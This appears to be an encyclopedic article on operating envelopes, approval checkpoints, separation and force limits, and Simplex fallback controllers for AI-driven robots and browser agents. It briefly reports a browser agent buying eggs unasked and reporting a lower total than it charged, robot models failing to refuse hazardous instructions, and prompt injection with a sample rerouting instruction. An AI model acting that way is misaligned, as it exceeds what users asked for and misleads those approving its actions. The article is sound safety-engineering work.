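# Safety envelopes and human approval checkpoints for AI agents that control robots or web browsers

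## What operating envelopes and approval checkpoints are

An AI agent is a software system in which a neural network chooses actions as well as words. It can turn a motor, click a button or submit a form, and some of these actions do harm before anyone can review them. Builders of these agents commonly rely on two safeguards. An operating envelope is the set of states and actions allowed to the agent, and something other than the agent enforces its limits. An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves, changes or refuses the next step. Both ideas are decades older than the neural networks that now control robots and web browsers.

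### Two agents and their loops

One example of an AI agent is a mobile robot arm that clears tables in a canteen full of people. It rolls between the tables, picks up plates and cups, and carries them to a hatch. Another is a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. Its user has told it to cancel one subscription and buy a printer part for under $60. It works in a browser where the user is logged in to a shop, an email account and many other services.

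Both agents run the same loop of observing, deciding and acting. The canteen robot decides with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one part of the network encodes the images and the instruction and another produces a batch of upcoming movements, called an action chunk. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives typical figures of 10 to 50 movements per chunk and, for a model called π0, a new call every 500 milliseconds. The robot works through the chunk, takes new pictures and calls the model again. The model gets no new pictures between calls, so a child who steps into the aisle just after a call does not affect the movements already queued.

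A browser agent works in the same kind of loop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into perception, decision and execution. The agent takes in a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or both. The model then picks an action, and the browser carries it out and returns a changed page. The agent's information is always partial, and it is sometimes out of date because a window can change after the screenshot. The paper also distinguishes the action a model selects from the authority the system exercises through it. Even a click, about the smallest action a browser agent can take, can carry enough authority to delete an account.

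### The two definitions, more exactly

At each turn of the loop, the agent is in some state $s$. For the robot, this includes the arm's position and speed and where people are. For the browser agent, it includes the open page, the logged-in accounts and the money spent so far. The agent proposes an action $a$. The operating envelope is a set $E$ of permissible pairs $(s, a)$, and if the proposed pair lies outside $E$, the action is blocked regardless of the model's reasoning. The checkpoints define a smaller set $C$ inside $E$. If the pair is in $C$, the action waits for a person's approval, and if it is elsewhere in $E$, the action goes ahead at once. For the printer errand, $E$ might allow only actions on a few websites and payments of up to $60 in total, while $C$ covers clicking the button that places the order.

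It matters a great deal that something other than the agent enforces the limits. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested models in 91 simulated household scenes where following an otherwise harmless instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. Twelve were general vision-language models that moved the robot by calling motion tools. When asked, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but when controlling the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Eight vision-language-action models, tested in the same scenes, almost never refused. They did little harm only because they could rarely complete the tasks, and they did more harm after further training on the tasks. Results from a simulated tabletop may not carry over to a canteen, but a limit that depends on the model acting on its own sense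 of danger seems unreliable.

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly without stalling or breaking up. For decades, pilots relied on training and their instruments to stay inside it. From the late 1980s, airliners such as the Airbus A320 had computers that enforced part of the envelope. In normal operation, these computers keep the aircraft from stalling however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick.

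Factories used a cruder envelope, a fence around the robot arm with a gate that cut the power when opened. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), an article on who is liable when robots hurt people, quotes a robot-company manager who says that industrial robots mostly stayed on specialist sites with trained operators, while robots now work in shopping centres and exhibition halls. The article also describes an accident at a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016. A member of staff pressed "forward" instead of "back", the robot drove into a glass panel, and a fragment cut a visitor's ankle. According to the manufacturer, the robot's face cover was open at the time, which had switched off its obstacle sensors. An operating envelope should still hold when someone opens a cover. Without a fence, other equipment has to keep the robot within its limits, for example by switching the arm to a simple fallback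 controller when the main one nears a limit.

### Why an agent needs both

An envelope limits the worst outcome without any information about what the user wants. If the payment system refuses anything that would take the total above $60, the user can lose at most $60 in purchases, whether the model misreads a price or a fraudulent page deceives it. The cap doesn't prevent other harms, such as a leaked address. It also allows the wrong printer part at $45, and it can't determine what to do when the subscription company offers three months at half price instead of cancelling. Similarly, a speed limit makes the canteen arm gentler around people but doesn't help it decide whether to clear a half-full plate whose owner may have gone to fetch a coffee.

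A small accident from 2025 shows how an agent can stay within a spending limit and still do something the user didn't ask for. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and tip, though Fowler had asked only for a search. A $60 cap would have allowed the order, and only a question to the user could have stopped it.

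OpenAI had trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation, but this time it did not. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, over 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have, so it failed to ask in about one case in twelve. Operator's confirmations were not quite checkpoints under the definition above, because nothing forced the agent to stop in those remaining cases.

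Checkpoints alone are not enough either. The canteen robot's model is called twice a second, so a person approving every chunk of its movements would face 600 requests in five minutes. Browser agents act more slowly, but their reviewers still develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as requests accumulate.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, distinguish checks a computer can make from decisions that need the user. A computer can check a rule such as "read only files in this project folder" instantly and without ambiguity. Whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in that folder depends on how the user works, and if the instruction leaves that out, even a more capable model cannot supply it. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 16 let users set the agent's scope and 15 ask for approval while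 the agent runs, so at least ten do both. The products prominently include well-known coding agents, so these counts are a better guide to software than to robots.

They also make the stronger claim that human participation is more fundamental than any automated check on intent, and they take the absence of such checks from all 21 products as confirmation. That inference is shaky, because what companies ship is evidence of what they find practical, which is not the same as what prevents harm. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) had also already described a separate model in Google's browser that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and vetoes those that do not fit. The narrower point still holds that the user has to supply the facts about what they want, because the user is the one who has them.

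### Where the harm comes from

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website. The scheme also covers the canteen if "website" is replaced with "surroundings".

An ordinary approval checkpoint gives no protection against a harmful user. Someone who tells a browser agent to cancel an ex-partner's subscription will also approve the cancellation. Protection has to come from the operating envelope, the model's refusal, or an approver other than the user.

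Model error is a more mundane problem, such as when the agent picks the cartridge for the wrong printer or the robot arm closes on a phone beside a plate. A checkpoint can work well against such errors if the person sees what the agent is actually about to do. Fowler's agent reported a total of $19.68 for its $31.43 order, and an approval request showing the lower figure would have misled the person approving it.

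An agent's surroundings can mislead it by accident, as when a glass door looks like open space to a camera, or because someone intended them to. Attackers mislead browser agents through prompt injection, which is placing text in a web page or document to make an agent act against its user's wishes. For example, a review on the printer shop's page might contain an instruction to ship the order to a different address. The envelope matters most in these cases because it still limits what the agent can do after the injected text has changed the model's plan.

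Some accidents do not fit this scheme well. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) describes a collision in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, on 14 November 2026. A boy walking towards a serving robot looked back for a moment and walked into it. Hot soup spilled on his arm and caused second-degree burns. No one had given a harmful order, and nothing had deceived the robot. A checkpoint would not have helped either, since anyone asked to approve carrying soup to a table would have said yes. The child's guardian called for lids or guards and for hot dishes to be carried lower on the robot. These measures belong in the operating envelope, which for a machine among people has to cover what it carries as well as how it moves.

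### How the canteen differs from the browser

Robots and browser agents differ most plainly in how much time there is to intervene. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested models that watch household robots and warn of unsafe actions. The paper's own monitor took 3.10 seconds to respond, which it describes as fast enough to help with immediate hazards, while a delay of 6.25 seconds would probably be too long. Even three seconds is a long time when a collision is imminent, because a robot rolling at one metre per second covers three metres in that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that a correct intervention can lose its value because of the delay it adds. The printer part, by contrast, will usually sit in the shopping basket until the user answers. The harm then happens with a single click, without a slow approach that would give a bystander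 time to intervene.

Pausing a browser agent usually does little harm, but an item may sell out, a subscription may renew, or the page may change between the user's approval and the agent's click. A robot that freezes can be a hazard, for example if it is holding a tray of hot dishes over someone's shoulder or blocking a fire exit. It needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm, and staying motionless is not always safe.

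Robots can cause irreversible harm, such as burns, but some browser actions can't be undone either. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical user tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be reversed within minutes. The other five included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date, which could have caused physical harm. These figures are from January 2025, and current models are far more capable, but the kinds of error are worth keeping in mind.

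Hostile text is mainly a problem for the browser agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a possible source of malicious instructions. Defences have improved quickly. Attacks still succeeded against Operator in 23% of 31 test scenarios, all of which had fooled earlier versions. For Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan when attackers had 15 attempts. Zero in 129 is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. The canteen robot encounters much less text, but the same network processes its camera images and its instructions, so a printed sign in view is also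 an input.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A checkpoint is one of several places to put a person. The classic map of the options comes from deep water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers might share control of remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The levels that matter most for agents lie in the middle:

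| Level | What the computer does | Form of oversight | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving each action | The action does not happen |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Supervising with power to interrupt | The action happens |
| 7 | Does the job and then reports what it did | Reviewing afterwards | The action has already happened |

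The last column matters most. An absent or distracted person causes delay at level 5 but makes the system less safe at level 6. This is why Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. Reviewing an action afterwards protects people only if somebody can still undo it or learn from it before the next one. In the case of Fowler's egg order, a system meant for level 5 ran at level 7 for one purchase, and the first sign of the purchase was a credit-card alert.

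An agent can work at different levels for different parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each with its own level. These stages correspond closely to the observe, decide, act loop. The browser agent can search shops and compare prices without supervision, then wait for approval at level 5 before it pays. The canteen robot has to make individual movements inside its envelope without asking, while an attendant with a stop button supervises at level 6. It can still wait for approval at level 5 before it acts on the half-full plate.

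## Setting distance, speed, force and area limits for a robot

To build an operating envelope for the canteen arm, an engineer usually lists the hazards, such as the arm hitting someone, states the conditions in which the robot may work, and then sets a limit for each hazard that a sensor can check. Most of the formulas for these limits come from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents: ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new one absorbs most of the 2016 specification. The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the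 tool, the load and the task as well as on the arm.

### From hazards to limits

An assessor needs facts about the robot and its surroundings before listing what could go wrong. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) starts with the robot's shape, functions, sensors and battery, then covers the floor, free space, obstacles and visibility. The list of hazards should cover more than normal work. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has 22 kinds of task to consider, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10. In the canteen, someone will also wipe the arm down, update its software and push it out of the way when its battery dies.

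Nobody can list in advance all the tasks of a robot that takes spoken instructions. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model examine each new command before the robot plans anything. The model fills in a 12-cell grid, checking the task, the environment and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. Part of its task is to identify what makes this type of action dangerous with this type of object in any setting. A model can miss a hazard as easily as a person can, so the grid seems better as an addition to a fixed list than as a replacement for it.

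The second step is to define the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system can operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) contrasts it with the target operational domain, which covers the conditions in which the vehicle has to operate. The canteen arm's design domain might be a level, dry floor, normal lighting, people at walking pace and loads of up to 5 kg. Its target domain is the canteen at lunchtime, with a wet patch on the floor and children running. The builder has to close that gap, either by making the robot more capable or by running it only after lunch. Otherwise, the limits set in later steps will be unreliable, since a braking distance measured on a dry floor is too short for a wet one.

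The third step gives each hazard a quantity and a limit. A first version for the canteen might look like this:

| Hazard | What a sensor can check | Form of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone walking past | Distance to the nearest person | A minimum distance for each speed |
| The gripper traps a hand against a table | Contact force and arm speed | A maximum force, and a low speed near surfaces |
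| The arm strikes a seated diner's face | Height of the arm and position of heads | A region the arm may not enter |
| The robot rolls onto a staircase | Position on a map | A boundary |

The canteen's builder can use the factory formulas but cannot assume they are enough, because several of the standard's exclusions apply to the canteen arm. The second part of the 2025 standard (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots that the public can access. It also excludes the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile platform, of processing food, and of places where the public or non-working adults have access.

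### How far away people have to be

The first row of the table calls for speed and separation monitoring. Under this method, the robot may move only while it could still stop before touching anyone. The smallest distance that allows this is the protective separation distance, $S_p$. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

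The terms follow the order of events. After a sensor detects a person, the robot keeps moving at speed $v_r$ for a reaction time $t_r$, because the signal has not yet reached the brakes. The robot then brakes for a time $t_s$. The person keeps walking towards it at speed $v_h$ during both periods.

- $S_h = v_h(t_r + t_s)$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- $S_r = v_r t_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
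- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. With steady deceleration, its average speed is half its initial speed, so $S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} v_r t_s$.
- $C$ is how far a part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the canteen arm moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and needs 0.3 m for the last three terms together. For the person, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed from another ISO standard. The distance is then

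$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.0 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.19 \text{ m}.$$

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m, more than half of this distance. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, its braking time halves to 0.15 seconds. The terms become 0.40, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.30 m, and the total falls to about 0.79 m. Slowing down helps mainly because the person has less time to walk toward the robot before it stops.

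Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance, since both the person and the robot are moving. The monitor described earlier that took 3.10 seconds to warn of household hazards would increase the distance to about 9 m, which is more than many canteens have between tables. If the stop had to wait half a second for the next call to the robot's own model, the distance would still be about 2.2 m. Builders therefore usually use a laser scanner wired to the brakes to trigger the stop.

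Svarny and colleagues did the same calculation for a real arm with a top speed of 1 m/s. It reacted in 0.1 seconds and braked in 0.43, which gave a stopping distance of 1.17 m with almost no margins. Allowing for the size of heads, wrists and robot joints around the points their camera tracked increased this to between 1.28 and 1.38 m. As in the canteen example, they used the average speed during braking, which they describe as a slight departure from the standard's very conservative requirements. Using the full speed throughout would add 0.15 m in the canteen. The average is reasonable to use if someone has measured how the loaded arm slows down, and risky otherwise.

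The assumption about walking speed is more doubtful because it suits a factory with trained adults. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the canteen distance from 1.19 to 1.75 m.

An arm needs the calculation the other way round too, because the distance keeps changing as people move. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the current distance $S$ to cap the robot's speed. With steady deceleration $a$ and total margins $M$, solving the formula for speed gives

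$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a t_r)^2 + 2a(S - M)} - a t_r - v_h.$$

The canteen arm brakes at about 3.3 m/s², so it may move at 1.0 m/s when the nearest person is 1.19 m away and at 0.78 m/s when that person is 1 m away. At 0.46 m, the permitted speed reaches zero. Diners often sit closer than that to their plates, and the same limits apply to them because a hand can reach for a glass about as fast as a person walks. With this method alone, the arm could clear only tables that people have already left.

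### How hard the robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact with a moving robot, provided the contact stays below a limit for the part of the body involved. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm bumps into someone who can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a part of the body against something and keeps pressing. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explains in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that squeezing can do significant damage to a trapped hand, while people can tolerate a much harder impact.

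DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, prints the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The full table covers 29 points on the body. These are some of the values, with forces in newtons (140 N is roughly the weight of 14 kg):

| Body region | Clamping force | Brief impact force | Clamping pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No allowance for impact | 110 N/cm² |
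| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

A contact must meet both the force and the pressure limit. Edges and corners usually reach the pressure limit first, while broad or padded surfaces usually reach the force limit first. A fork whose tines touch the back of a hand over 0.05 cm² would reach 200 N/cm² with a push of 10 N. ISO/TS 15066 does not permit sharp contacts anyway, so the canteen arm should carry cutlery in a closed tray. Nelson Shea similarly asks whether a weak robot is still acceptable when it is handling a knife.

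The contact limit for the face is so low that it makes sense to keep the arm away from it. DGUV advises designers to use the layout to prevent contact with the head, for example by restricting the arm's range and moving its large sweeps lower. This is easier at a workbench than in a canteen, where a seated adult's head, or a standing child's, may be level with the tray.

Force limits also imply a speed limit. The usual model treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. When the arm hits someone, the spring has to absorb the energy of their relative motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$. A spring pushed to force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so

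$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}, \qquad m_r = \frac{M_r}{2} + m_L.$$

Here $m_h$ is the effective mass of the body part, $M_r$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the load. Svarny and colleagues used an arm with $M_r$ = 23.9 kg and no load. For an impact on the chest, with $m_h$ = 40 kg, $k$ = 25,000 N/m and a limit of 240 N on one square centimetre, they calculated a speed limit of 0.50 m/s and chose 0.42 m/s to be safe.

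Adding 5 kg of crockery to that arm lowers the result to 0.44 m/s. The loss is modest because speed depends on the square root of the mass and the person can recoil. A hand trapped against a table can't recoil, and hands are stiffer, at 75,000 N/m. A rough version of the same calculation, with the unloaded arm and a broad contact surface, gives 0.15 m/s if the first force peak has to stay under 140 N, and 0.30 m/s if that peak may briefly reach the impact limit, as DGUV allows. The motors then have to stop pushing as well, and a kinetic energy formula can't guarantee that they will. DGUV therefore expects installers to measure the forces with an instrument, and considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this method.

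The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a separate class for robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. These robots may use less reliable safety functions than larger ones because the arm itself can do less harm. A canteen robot built within those limits would be slow, but its safety would be much easier to justify.

It is harder to say how far the limits can be trusted. DGUV explains that the pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and are set at the third quartile of their pain thresholds. Read literally, this means about three in four subjects felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits, which DGUV considered sufficiently conservative, came from a review of 180 earlier publications. Behrens and Elkmann (2019, *From Head to Toe*) then tested volunteers directly and recorded preliminary pain thresholds at the breastbone of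 about 60 N for clamping and 120 N for impact, less than half the adopted limits. Their smaller study of injuries also found that bruising or swelling can begin before pain does.

A later ISO draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), is also stricter. It proposes limits of 22 to 43 N for sustained contact and 44 to 120 N for impacts, and allows the higher values only for contacts that happen to the same person at most once a day. It covers only adults and only contact up to the shoulders. ISO sent the draft back to its committee, so it is not a settled replacement. Still, a builder whose robot works among the public would be wise to treat 140 N on the chest as a ceiling and aim well below it.

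The two methods work well together. Svarny and colleagues tested five arrangements in which a person repeatedly reached into the robot's workspace. The fastest arrangement slowed the arm to 0.42 m/s when any tracked body part came within 1.33 m, and stopped it only when the head came within 0.60 m. In the canteen, the arm could cross the aisle under a distance limit, then slow down near a seated diner and rely on force limits. The camera in the experiment had no safety rating, so the setup demonstrates the principle but is not a design to copy.

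### Zones, geofences and following distances

A scanner on a factory robot often divides the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the common arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed when a person is in the green zone, slows down when they are in the yellow zone and stops if they enter the red zone. Driverless warehouse trucks carry the scanner and commonly switch to longer zones as they speed up. Zones are simple to test and explain, but they are coarse. A fixed zone around an arm has to cover the arm's whole reach, even when the arm is folded. For an arm with a reach of 0.8 m, Svarny and colleagues needed a stop zone of 1.97 m from the base, before allowing for body size, compared with 1.17 m when they measured from the moving parts.

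A geofence is a boundary on a map. The drone maker DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013 to keep pilots from straying into restricted airspace, such as the areas around airports and prisons. Fortune (2015) reported plans to add temporary restrictions, for instance over stadiums during events, and noted that an airline might have good reasons to use drones. Location alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an authorised flight from a careless one.

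DJI has since stopped blocking these flights in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot and leaves the decision to them. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* confirms this and reports that parts of Europe had the same change from January 2024. DJI argues that aviation authorities now publish official maps, that drones broadcast their identity, and that responsibility belongs with the operator. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* describes the timing as surprising, since the change came soon after a small DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft collided over the Los Angeles wildfires.

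DJI's argument has some merit for a human pilot who knows the law, but it does not apply to an AI agent, because a learned model could keep flying the drone despite the warning. So the canteen robot's boundary at the top of the stairs has to stop the wheels rather than only issue a warning.

Cars need a limit that works at speed among other moving vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one at the driving-technology company Mobileye, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same lane:

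$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$, pessimistically assuming that it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance if it brakes only as hard as it must. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance when it brakes as hard as it can, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

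Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum. This guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance in the example would rise to about 65 m. Normal traffic couldn't flow under assumptions like that, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask regulators to settle on reasonable values.

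*VLM-CASE* (2026) cites earlier research which found that braking ability and road friction vary too much for parameters fixed at design time, which end up either unsafe or too conservative on real roads. It proposes using a vision-language model to adapt them to the surroundings. That could recover some of the speed lost to conservative limits, but it also makes the limits depend on a model's output again. A cautious version would let the model tighten the limits but never loosen them beyond a fixed minimum.

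The distance formula for robots assumes that a person walks straight at the machine, without slowing down, until it has stopped. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule for automated cars, assumes that others behave reasonably and aims to make sure that the car never causes an accident. That approach is fair for licensed drivers sharing a motorway but is a poor guide around children. The boy in Pocheon who walked into a serving robot was burned regardless of who was at fault.

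### Signs that a limit is wrong

A limit that is too strict shows up first as false stops, in which a safe action triggers a block or pause. Bajrami and colleagues describe a trade-off in sizing the protective zone around a robot in a factory cell. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but it reaches into places where people are only passing by, and each of them stops the robot. A small zone stops the robot less often but forces it to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

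Their remedy was to watch for several shifts with a camera that had no control over the robot. They replayed the recorded walking paths against each candidate zone, counted the stops each would have caused, and picked the zone with the lowest value of

$$c_s \lambda + c_p\left(1 - \frac{v}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of stops, $v$ is the highest speed the zone allows and $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the robot's normal speed. The weights $c_s$ and $c_p$ are the production time lost to stops and to slow running. The calculation compared only zones that met the separation formula. In one cell, the safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells, though most of the data is unpublished because of confidentiality agreements. A safety engineer still had to approve each change.

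The same method would suit a canteen, where the lunch queue may pass through the zone every few seconds. But it needs recordings of ordinary days, which are little help in predicting rare events. During a fire alarm, for example, someone may run through a corner that the camera's map shows as empty.

False stops can become a safety problem, because someone who has to restart the robot ten times in a lunch hour has a motive to tape over the scanner or wedge a cover open. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition adds guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations, and that its risk assessment has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a survey of German system integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. This is evidence of pressure to relax limits, but it doesn't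 show how often people disable guards. A builder can at least log every stop and restart, investigate any sensor that suddenly reports nothing, and officially shorten the zone before staff find their own ways to do so.

A limit that is too loose is harder to spot, because the robot runs smoothly until someone gets hurt. The most worrying case is a hazard that has no limit at all. If a kitchen worker tells the canteen robot to take a hot pan of soup to the hatch, the arm can keep its distance, stay within every force limit and remain inside its boundary, and still scald somebody. The factory standard does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal, and the draft on contact limits excludes hot surfaces.

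The safety stop can itself cause the accident. When the arm brakes at 3.3 m/s², the surface of the soup tilts by about 19 degrees. In a pan 16 cm wide, the level at one side rises by almost 3 cm, not counting any sloshing. Braking at 1 m/s² would keep the rise under 1 cm, but the robot would need a second to stop, and the separation distance would grow from 1.19 to 2.66 m. If the canteen doesn't have that much room, the robot has to travel more slowly, carry only pans with locked lids, or refuse hot loads, which a temperature sensor in the gripper could enforce.

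Guide words can help analysts find such gaps before an accident. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies a method called SHARD, in which analysts take each service the robot performs and ask what would happen if it failed to occur, occurred without a valid trigger, or came too early. For the canteen arm's grip, "too early" means letting go before the pan is over the hatch. The analysts then record the causes, the effects and any existing protection. To describe the effects, they have to ask what is in the pan. The paper warns that the analysis loses much of its value if the real system differs from the analysts' understanding of it. That risk is considerable with a learned controller, because no design document lists every movement the arm might make.

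## Enforcing limits on a robot run by a learned controller

An engineer can find the line that limits the arm's speed in a conventional robot program, but a vision-language-action model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and no identifiable group of them means "keep away from people". Nobody can test every input either, since there are more than $10^{360{,}000}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A sample of test runs can also mislead. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested an off-the-shelf drone controller and a learned one. Both flew well for most of the mission but swung dangerously off course during a few manoeuvres.

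Safer training helps but is not enough. In the simulated tests of *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), more varied training data made robots move more safely, but a clear gap remained between completing tasks and strictly respecting safety limits. Google DeepMind (2026) lists limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation of its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which matters in a canteen, where unfamiliar situations arise every day.

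Builders treat the model as untrusted and enforce the limits in a much smaller program between the model and the motors. That program can switch the motors to a simpler controller when the robot nears a limit, or it can correct the model's commands one by one.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The standard design for switching is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed before neural networks controlled robots in earnest. It has three parts. The main controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback controller does very little, perhaps only braking, and engineers have proved that it keeps the robot safe. A small, verified decision module chooses which of the two drives the motors. In the version that Desai and colleagues built, it repeats these steps at a fixed interval:

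1. It reads the robot's position and speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It works out where the robot could be by the next check if the main controller stays in charge.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot inside its envelope from there, the main controller's command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.
4. Once the robot is well inside its envelope again, the main controller gets the motors back.

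The third step is the switching rule, and it has to look ahead because a heavy machine cannot stop at once. Suppose the canteen robot rolls towards a table at $v$ = 1 m/s, takes $t_r$ = 0.1 seconds to react, brakes at $a$ = 2 m/s² and has to keep a margin $m$ of 0.2 m. The fallback controller must take over at a distance of

$$d_{\text{switch}} = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m = 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.55 \text{ m}.$$

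If the robot is still moving at full speed 0.3 m from the table, no controller can prevent a collision, because stopping takes 0.35 m. At half speed, the switching distance falls to 0.31 m. The reaction time has to include the wait for the next check, so a module that checks less often has to switch earlier. The rule assumes that the obstacle stands still. Allowing for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, as the separation formula does, raises the switching distance to 1.51 m.

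Braking is not always a sufficient fallback. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) applied the design to a simulated artificial pancreas in which a neural network sets the insulin dose. An excessive dose can't be undone, and the fallback controller can only switch off the pump, so the decision module has to predict the patient's blood sugar and step in before the pump delivers a harmful dose. The canteen robot has the same problem when it tips a jug, because stopping the arm does not put the water back.

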